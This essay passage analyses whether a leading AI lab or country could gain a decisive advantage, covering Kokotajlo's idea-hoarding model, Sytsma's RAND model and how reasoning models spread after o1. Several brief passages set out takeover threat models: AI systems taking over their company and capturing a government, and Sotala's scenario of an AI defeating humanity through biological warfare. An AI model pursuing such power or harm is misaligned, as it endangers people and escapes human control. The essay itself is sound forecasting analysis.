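| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1 year |
| 5 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 1 year |
| 10 | 204,800 | 102,400 | 102,400 | 1 year |

The gap between the projects grows without limit, but the rival always needs exactly one year to reach the leader's current position. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart.

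In the table, the leader also stays twice as far along as its rival. The ratio can widen too if growth keeps accelerating. Researcher Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) models national economies this way, with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. In this model, larger economies grow at a faster rate, so an initial advantage compounds.

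Suppose the leader's output is 1/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, and the rival follows the same path one year later. The leader begins with 10 per cent more output than its rival. It has twice as much after nine years and eleven times as much after 9.9 years, although it is still one year ahead and neither project has made a jump. The formula gives infinite output in year ten, so it can describe growth only before some limit takes hold.

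So far this helps Kokotajlo's original case, but the case weakens when projects publish their research. He considers a leader that finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from public research. It is as if a strong wind were blowing on both cars and supplying 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration. The lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

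Suppose every project gains about 100 ideas a year, nearly all of them public, and the leader also has a hoard of 300 secret ideas. A rival needs three years to have as many ideas as the leader has today. If public research then speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, the same hoard puts the leader only about four months ahead. If the leader finds 100 new secrets over the next year and the rival finds 80, the gap grows to 320 ideas, but the leader is still only about four months ahead.

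To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secrets. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been during the twentieth century. He still believes that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress accelerates, and that long enough leads exist today. But he now thinks that a strong force automatically works against any one project dominating, to the extent that many projects contribute to the takeoff.

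### Whether power follows ideas or time

A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. If it did, the shrinking time lead might be harmless. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He said his model was "a bit janky" and there was probably a better one that tied power to ideas.

Kokotajlo shortens the required lead in proportion as progress speeds up, so the number of ideas it represents stays the same. A thirty-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas. So is the three-year lead he considers sufficient at 1,000 ideas a year, and so is a lead of 0.3 years at 10,000 ideas a year. A leader with 300 secret ideas therefore has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up.

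Even when the gap is counted in ideas, the original argument therefore fails unless the hoard grows. The gap passes 3,000 ideas by year five if every project keeps its discoveries to itself, as in the table, but it may never reach 3,000 if most discoveries are public. This assumes that 3,000 ideas give as much power when the world has 100,000 ideas as when it has 10,000, which nobody has tested. If power depends on the ratio instead, a fixed hoard gives less of an advantage as the public stock grows.

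The original argument is stronger if secrets leak slowly. Another commenter suggested that if a project's ability to keep secrets stays roughly constant while research accelerates, the project can hoard more and more ideas. If every secret reaches rivals two years after its discovery, however fast research is going, the leader always holds two years' worth of its own discoveries.

| Ideas found worldwide in a year | Secrets held if the leader finds 10% of them | Secrets held if the leader finds 30% of them |
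|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Here the hoard grows in step with research, so the time lead doesn't shrink. It stays at 0.2 years for a leader with 10 per cent of discoveries and 0.6 years for one with 30 per cent. The leader with 30 per cent passes 3,000 secrets if research speeds up a hundredfold, but not if it speeds up tenfold. The leader with 10 per cent falls short in both cases. This fits Kokotajlo's remark in his review that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage.

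The result depends heavily on the two-year delay. If secrets lasted only six months, the leader with 30 per cent would hold 1,500 of them at the hundredfold pace, half of what it needs. Kokotajlo agreed with the commenter that slow leaks would matter, but said it was unclear whether they would overcome the automatic shrinkage.

Whether the delay would stay fixed depends on how ideas spread between AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, job changes and the reconstruction of competitors' methods from public information among the ways this happens today. Gossip and job changes happen at human speed, but reconstructing a method is research, so AI that accelerates research should accelerate it too.

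Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about this in August 2025 in the LessWrong comments on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo maintained that if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a Chinese product. He also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would replace the people who know the secrets. Davidson asked why inventing something should speed up more than copying it, when the copier starts with extra clues such as the product itself.

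Kokotajlo was imagining rivals whose human engineers would try to copy a superintelligent AI's work, while Davidson was imagining rivals that also had capable AI. Kokotajlo then agreed that if other countries had equally good AI, copying might speed up almost as much as research. Davidson agreed that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a country whose AI was six months out of date might well be too slow to catch up by copying. On this account, slow copying protects a leader whose rivals already have much worse AI far more than it protects one that is only slightly ahead.

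### Countries and companies

Christiano accepts part of Kokotajlo's conclusion. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agrees that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease. He expects this to take less and less time as economic and technological progress accelerates. He does not extend this to companies. A company would have to account for a large share of the world's spending to own more computing power than everyone else combined, and Christiano thinks anything that large is better described as a coalition of states.

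Another commenter observed that the thirty-year figure comes from countries that were already a substantial part of the world, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy.

Kokotajlo replied that size is a poor guide to who can take over. He estimates that Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population when he landed in Mexico, yet Cortés ruled it three years later. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the United States government from within, through lobbying and activism assisted by its technology, rather than fighting it. He usually assumes that the company's own AI systems have already taken over the company. This may be a more plausible route for a small organisation, but it depends on how easily institutions can be captured rather than on how many secret ideas the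 company has, so it has little to do with the hoarding model.

Forethought also considers a country more likely than a company to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks it would need more than half, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution makes this more plausible. Its share of world output rose eightfold, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

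He finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American companies would compete to sell their AI and new machines abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign firms would learn from what they bought. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

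A company has one advantage, which is that it can decide not to sell, but it has much further to grow. In Davidson's illustration, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires a trillion dollars' worth of machines and factories and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake the rest of the world in time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year at that stage. He later decided that faster growth was more plausible, because the relevant AI would be much more capable than he had first assumed.

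### Large gaps from small improvements

Other writers have distinguished power gaps from jumps without relying on Kokotajlo's model. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), stresses that a takeoff without jumps need not be slow. For example, between 2014 and 2018, one family of image generators went from crude black-and-white faces to nearly photographic ones through a series of papers, each improving slightly on the last.

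Barnett thinks that a nation or company could still pull ahead by a big margin. He gives the example of rifles, which improved slightly each decade without a surprising leap, yet gave countries that could manufacture them a large advantage over those that could not. The example doesn't show that a single country could pull far ahead, because several European countries could make rifles. Gradual improvement gave these countries a large advantage over the people they colonised, but not over each other. Barnett expects each AI system in a continuous takeoff to be only slightly better than its predecessors, including the ones that people use to monitor it.

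Three years earlier, Sotala had argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes vastly superhuman in a short time, would be sufficient for taking over the world but not necessary. An AI needs only enough offensive ability to overcome humanity's defences and the means to keep itself running afterwards. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill might be enough. Sotala's main example is biological warfare, combined with moderate skill in logistics and production.

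The threshold also varies with the AI's goals. An AI that is indifferent to human life would need less ability than one that has to keep people alive, because it could use cruder and more destructive methods. An AI that depends on power stations must avoid destroying the human society that runs them.

If Sotala is right, a fixed standard such as 3,000 ideas is misleading, because a few ideas in the right field could outweigh thousands elsewhere. But his scenario is about an AI against humanity, and a project with close rivals would also have to contend with their AI systems. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that progress in any one field may come in bursts, as researchers use up the easy discoveries, so different projects could be far ahead in different fields at different times. Kokotajlo thought this plausible, but suggested that if taking over the world requires many abilities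 at once, the bursts might average out and leave the projects roughly level overall. He was not sure of this.

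## RAND's model of a leader and a follower

In Kokotajlo's hoarding model, a lead lasts only if the leader keeps enough of its ideas to itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) describes ways a lead can grow even while the technology leaks to rivals. His model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower. The leader gets an early start with AI that can do any human job, and the model tracks the gap between the two economies over the next 20 years.

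Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, which is a lead that keeps widening itself until the follower has no realistic way to catch up. The distinction depends on whether the gap is growing, so a 5 per cent lead that compounds is a decisive economic advantage, while a leader whose AI is ten times as good as the follower's has only a head start if that ratio is falling. A decisive economic advantage is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because Sytsma does not claim that the richer economy could coerce the poorer one.

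### How the gaps change

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap (x) is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap (z) is how much more AI the leader has put to work across its economy. The hardware gap (h) is the leader's advantage in the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Halving a gap reduces the ratio to its square root, and doubling it squares the ratio. In Kokotajlo's example of two projects that double their ideas every year, the gap on this scale would stay constant because the leader always has twice as many ideas.

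In slightly simplified notation, the yearly changes are:

- change in x = φ + a·x + β·z
- change in z = ξ + ρ·x + b·z − τ·(z − h)
- change in h = ψ + μ·y + c·h

Here y is the income gap. The table explains the other terms and gives the range that Sytsma simulates for each.

| Term | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary boosts to the leader's technology, deployment and hardware during its head start | 0 to 1 |
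| a | How fast a technology gap closes through diffusion (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| b | How fast a deployment gap closes through imitation and market saturation | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| c | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
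| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The τ term applies only when z, the leader's advantage in deployment, is larger than h, its advantage in hardware. In that case h also replaces z in the technology equation, because developers learn only from systems that are running.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If investment responds quickly, income is proportional to technology multiplied by deployment, so a leader with twice the follower's technology and twice its deployment has four times its income. If investment responds slowly, the same leader starts with about 2.6 times the follower's income and approaches four times as it builds up its capital.

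The simplest case is a technology gap that remains after the head start has ended and gets no help from deployment. If a is −0.14, the gap halves in about five years (0.69 divided by 0.14). A leader whose technology is four times as good would be twice as good after five years and 1.4 times as good after ten. If a is 0.1, the gap reinforces itself and doubles in about seven years. A leader who starts twice as good would be four times as good after seven years and 16 times as good after 14.

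| Leader's technology at the start | After 20 years, if a = −0.14 | After 20 years, if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as good | 1.01 times | 2 times |
| 2 times as good | 1.04 times | 168 times |
| 10 times as good | 1.15 times | 24 million times |

When a is negative, even a tenfold lead almost disappears. When a is positive, a lead of 10 per cent grows, though it takes 20 years to become twofold. The last figure in the table is absurd because the equations have no upper limit.

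### Growing gaps without an explosion

A positive a is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. But a gap can also grow when a is negative and the technology is spreading to the follower. The leader deploys its AI more widely, learns from that experience, improves the AI and deploys it more widely still. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when

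β·ρ > a·b

The left side is the strength of the loop between deployment and learning, and the right side is the combined strength of diffusion and market saturation.

Suppose a and b are both −0.14, and the leader is equally far ahead in technology and deployment. If β and ρ are both 0.2, each gap adds 20 per cent of its size to the other every year and loses 14 per cent of its own. Both gaps therefore grow by about 6 per cent a year and double in under 12 years. If β and ρ are only 0.1, both gaps shrink by about 4 per cent a year.

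A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel, but it can also protect the leader. If the leader spends its extra income on hardware, it can run more AI, learn more and earn more. With fast investment, this hardware loop makes the gap grow when

β·μ > a·(c + μ)

For example, if a is −0.14, c is −0.2, μ is 0.05 and β is 0.5, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.021. The gap grows by about 1.3 per cent a year, so it would take more than fifty years to double. Under Sytsma's definition, this is a decisive economic advantage, although the follower would have decades to respond.

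### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The leader's head start varied in size and lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. With a technology boost of 0.5, the leader's AI would be about 65 per cent better than the follower's after a year, and with the maximum boost it would be about seven times as good after two years.

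He counted how many runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. At that point, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

| Head start | Return towards parity, fast investment | Reach 100-fold gap, fast investment | Return towards parity, slow investment | Reach 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
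| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the gap grows but stays below 100-fold. On average, the leader in these runs is only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

The leader and follower return towards parity in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start lasts. A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common, but not divergence itself. In this model, the size of the first advantage affects how far the two diverge, while feedback determines whether they diverge at all. A small lead can become enormous if the feedback tends to widen gaps, but even a large jump is not enough to put one side permanently ahead if it tends to close them.

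This result follows from the form of the equations. Doubling every gap also doubles every rate of change, so the gaps keep moving in the same direction. Sytsma also drew the feedback parameters independently of the head start, so a longer head start could not have changed the share of converging runs except by chance. The simulations therefore cannot test Bostrom's suggestion that a follower who drops too far behind loses the ability to copy. If he is right, a big enough jump could turn a closing gap into a growing one. The model also leaves out sudden breakthroughs, which Sytsma acknowledges could violate the smooth dynamics he assumes.

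Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it mainly through the hardware loop, and only two through the development flywheel alone. With these parameter ranges, roughly 85 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology would meet the flywheel's condition. But the leader's deployment soon outgrows its hardware, and the gap can then widen only as fast as income pays for more hardware.

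The explosive runs also reached a 100-fold gap sooner. According to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, they took a median of about 10 years, and some took only three, while the other runs took about 14.5 years.

Sytsma then had the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective of his two policies, "full-stack denial", tries to slow the leader's research and stop it from expanding its hardware. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. The second figure is low partly because Sytsma assumes the policy lowers a by just 0.06. Since a can be as high as 0.50, the technology gap remains self-reinforcing in most of these runs.

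He concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the explosive runs, where even strong denial worked only about a quarter of the time if it began early, and much less often if it began later. But force made a big difference in the other runs. With the same fivefold trigger, the weakest version of the policy succeeded in only 30 per cent of them. These percentages are based on about 80 runs.

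### How often the model assumes an explosion

Between 39 and 62 per cent of runs reach a 100-fold gap, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. Most of this divergence comes from the model's assumptions, so the percentages don't estimate the probability of such a gap. A positive value of the parameter *a* always makes the gap grow in this model, and Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of runs, or roughly 2,500 of the 4,000.

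About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive a, meaning self-reinforcing technology, reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. More than half of those 1,500 returned towards parity. If only a tenth of the runs had assumed self-reinforcing technology, the overall share reaching a 100-fold gap would have been around 13 per cent. Self-reinforcement would still appear important, but extreme gaps would no longer seem about as likely as not.

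The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma bases it on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up AI software progress. He then assumes, for simplicity, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.26, and the share of runs with a positive a would fall from 62 to 47 per cent.

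The conversion also has a problem. A leader whose research runs faster by a fixed amount adds the same amount to the gap every year, but the equation's a·x term adds more each year as the gap widens. The two amounts match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger gaps, the equation gives the leader a bigger advantage than the estimate supports.

### How fast followers catch up

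The model also assumes that the follower closes the same percentage of the gap whatever its size. Sytsma notes that this percentage might rise as the gap widens, because the follower has more to gain from imitation. If so, some growing gaps would close, and others would level off at a very large size.

Technology may also diffuse too slowly in his model. Even at the fastest rate he simulates, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, diffusion alone would halve it in six and a half months. Neither rate was measured directly. The six-and-a-half-month figure comes from a scenario that assumes a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped.

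*Agreements Have a Clock* also treats each side's own research separately from diffusion, which changes the predicted effect of a jump. If the leader gains three points of capability a month from its own research, the follower gains one, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of the gap each month, the gap settles at 20 points. At that size, diffusion closes two points a month, exactly offsetting the leader's faster research. If a jump opened a gap of 100 points, it would shrink back towards 20 unless the leader's research also stayed faster than before.

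Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures don't measure how fast an existing gap would close, because the leader may have been making new advances as quickly as old ones spread. They do suggest that the American lead in models had not begun to compound. Sytsma answers that the gaps in deployment and hardware could still grow even if the models converged.

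### An explosion that everyone shares

Sytsma calls every run with a positive *a* an intelligence explosion, but his equations contain only the gaps between the two economies. An explosion that lifted both economies equally would leave the gap *x* unchanged. By using a positive *a*, Sytsma therefore assumes both that AI speeds up AI research and that the leader keeps most of the benefit.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why these assumptions should be kept separate. Its model compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the first effect is stronger, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. When several organisations learn from each other, the whole field can amplify its gains even though no single organisation could alone.

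In an example with two similar companies, each improvement worth 1 leads in the next cycle to a further 0.6 at the company that made it and 0.5 at the other. Alone, each company's gains would fade, because 0.6 is less than 1. Together, the companies' gains sustain each other, growing from 1 to 1.1 after one cycle and 1.21 after two, while the gap between the companies falls from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01.

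If an improvement instead led to a further 1.2 at the company that made it and only 0.1 at the other, the gap would grow by 10 per cent per cycle. The change in the gap depends on how much more the leader gains from its own improvement than its rival does. Strong self-improvement does not necessarily widen the gap, because the same improvement may help the rival almost as much.

### Economies and companies

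Sytsma models economic blocs. He says the model also applies to individual countries, but he does not extend it to companies. He treats the blocs as separate economies and does not model trade between them, which could widen or narrow the gaps. With the foreign sales that *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts, for example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. The leader's technology would then increase the follower's deployment and physical capital.

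Some of the feedback could be stronger for companies than for economies. Sytsma's upper limit for μ corresponds to an economy putting an extra 10 per cent of its output into AI infrastructure, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation. An AI company can spend most of its revenue on computing and raise more money from investors, so a lead in sales could turn into a lead in hardware much faster.

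Diffusion could also be stronger between companies in the same country, since they share a labour market and can rent from the same data-centre operators. A company that falls behind in hardware can find a rich partner, whereas a country cannot easily draw on another country's economy. Sytsma's parameters come from evidence about whole economies, such as the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build chip factories, so his percentages do not apply to a race between AI laboratories.

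## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Sytsma had to assume how fast AI technology spreads from a leader to a follower, but the dates for one important method are on record. OpenAI released the first reasoning model on 12 September 2024, and at least five other developers had announced their own by the end of February 2025.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Users could already get ordinary models to do this by asking them to work step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to do it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed.

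### How large the jump was

OpenAI first released an early version, o1-preview, but published scores for the full o1 on the same day. The table compares both with GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, and with R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
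| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Each company tested its own models, so small differences between o1 and R1 mean little. The step from GPT-4o to o1-preview was large on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong school students, where the score rose from between one and two correct answers to almost seven. The gains were much smaller on MMLU, where GPT-4o already scored 88 per cent. In blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

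A single benchmark can exaggerate or hide a jump in capabilities, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later, scores about eight points higher.

In the October 2025 edition of the index, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, at 130. Three months later, o1-preview scored 134.6 and o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day, scored 136.8. The top score therefore rose 4 points in 15 months, then about 7 in the next three. At the earlier pace, o1-preview's gain would have taken about 17 months and o1-mini's about 25.

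I wouldn't lean on those numbers too hard.

 

Each score has a margin of error of a few points, and GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that any trend starting from it looks flat. The result is very different at the pace that followed o1. The frontier rose 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and at that rate o1-mini's gain equaled less than five months of progress.

The second reading fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, although it is estimated to have started five months before o1-preview. On this evidence, o1 was a clear jump on mathematics and programming, but on the broader ECI it looks more like an early point on a steeper trend.

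OpenAI's own charts also show accuracy on AIME rising smoothly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, and likewise with the computing power used for each answer. The progress therefore seemed sudden partly because the public saw none of the weaker versions before the release.

### The models that followed

OpenAI's rivals were close behind before the jump. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), matched the best closed model until o1-mini appeared. The table gives the announcement dates of several reasoning models.

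| Model | Developer | Announced | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| o1 (full version) | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 2025 | about 130 |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| R1, updated version | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 258 |

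The replication time depends on what counts as replication. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model 11 weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek took a little over four months to beat the AIME score that OpenAI had reported for the full o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, a composite of the period's most important benchmarks. On this measure, R1 began 12.1 points behind o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with the May update, eight and a half months after o1-preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues add that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work, which is a reason to take the longer figure seriously.

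Some rivals may have been much faster in private. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working version within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If true, Anthropic had the method for five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

OpenAI announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025. By the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3's ECI score, so Chinese developers took longer to match o3 than o1. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was roughly level with o3 by June 2025, so OpenAI's early start had not become a lasting lead over its largest American rival.

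### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its method along with the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model it already had. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with no human examples of reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked them, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or by running code against test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did answers that kept the reasoning and the final result in their proper places. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group:

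score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, ignoring the reward for format. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the starting model can already solve the problem sometimes.

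DeepSeek's starting model answered 15.6 per cent of AIME questions correctly. After training, it answered 77.9 per cent correctly, or 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. During training, the model's answers grew longer and it went back to check its earlier reasoning more often.

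R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek added several stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language, trained on a broader set of examples that included ordinary writing, and finished with a round that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. These stages made the model much better for general use, but most of its mathematical ability came from the first, simple recipe, since the final R1 beat R1-Zero by only two points on AIME.

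The recipe was also quick to apply because it added a stage to an existing model, so a rival with a good language model did not need to build a new one. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including the base model. Its estimate for o1, which is speculative, is 4 × 10²⁵. If the new method had required ten times as much computing power as earlier models, DeepSeek would probably have taken much longer.

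### How the method could have spread

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 using large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that results improved with more training and more time per answer. It published a few examples of o1-preview's reasoning, but not the algorithm, the training data or the size of the model, and it showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the full chains include competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning.

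DeepSeek may already have been on the way to the method, since its researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1. Cloutier and colleagues say that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time per answer. LifeArchitect's *o1: Smarter than we think* (2024) cites an August 2024 paper from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that extra computing time could let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model could already sometimes solve.

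The announcement of o1 then showed everyone that this line of research worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success encouraged others to try. The bombing of Hiroshima had the same effect on Soviet leaders. Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. Their system was less accurate, scoring 80 per cent on a standard measure compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

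Whether DeepSeek used distillation is disputed. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say they trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly absorbed some of those models' knowledge. But they deny deliberately adding such material during the last phase of the base model's training.

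Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they largely have to trust DeepSeek's account of it. The published method does limit how much distillation could explain. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so a rival could not simply collect it and train on it. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent came from reinforcement learning that checked its answers against known results, which requires no other model. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the base model sometimes finds, and Guo and colleagues credit the base model's ability to find them to the reasoning in its training data. Answers from OpenAI's models may have been in that data and contributed to this ability.

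Nobody can say how many of the 130 days each route saved. The answer matters for future leads because a leader can restrict access to its model's outputs but cannot release a product without revealing that the product works.

### Distillation on a larger scale

Epoch AI reports that by 2026 Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At around 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each, that would be at least 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to teach smaller models to reason.

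Some of those smaller models kept most of R1's performance, but the smallest lost much of it. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, one with 7 billion 55.5 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI's Anson Ho tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company reach broad frontier abilities with several times less computing power. He doubts that it makes up for a tenfold shortage, which is roughly what many Chinese developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

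Ho also points out that distillation mainly helps a company catch up. To overtake the leader, a follower needs its own ideas and probably its own reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn many reasoning skills by trial and error. The leader can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers.

It is not always clear which lab is copying which. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the patterns suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, since he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

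### How to compute a lag in months

The spread of reasoning models is one case. Epoch AI has also measured the usual lag across all language models since 2023. It calculates how long ago the most capable models were at the follower's current level.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in the May 2026 edition of the ECI. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier to 153.5 on 18 November. The frontier had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score five months before the model was released. A lag measured this way grows every day until the follower releases something better, so by 28 May it was more than six months, although neither score had changed.

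Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI also needs a rule for ties. In its study of January to May 2026, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This gives an average lag of four months. The rule favours followers, and models with noisier scores tie more easily. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

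| Source | Followers | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
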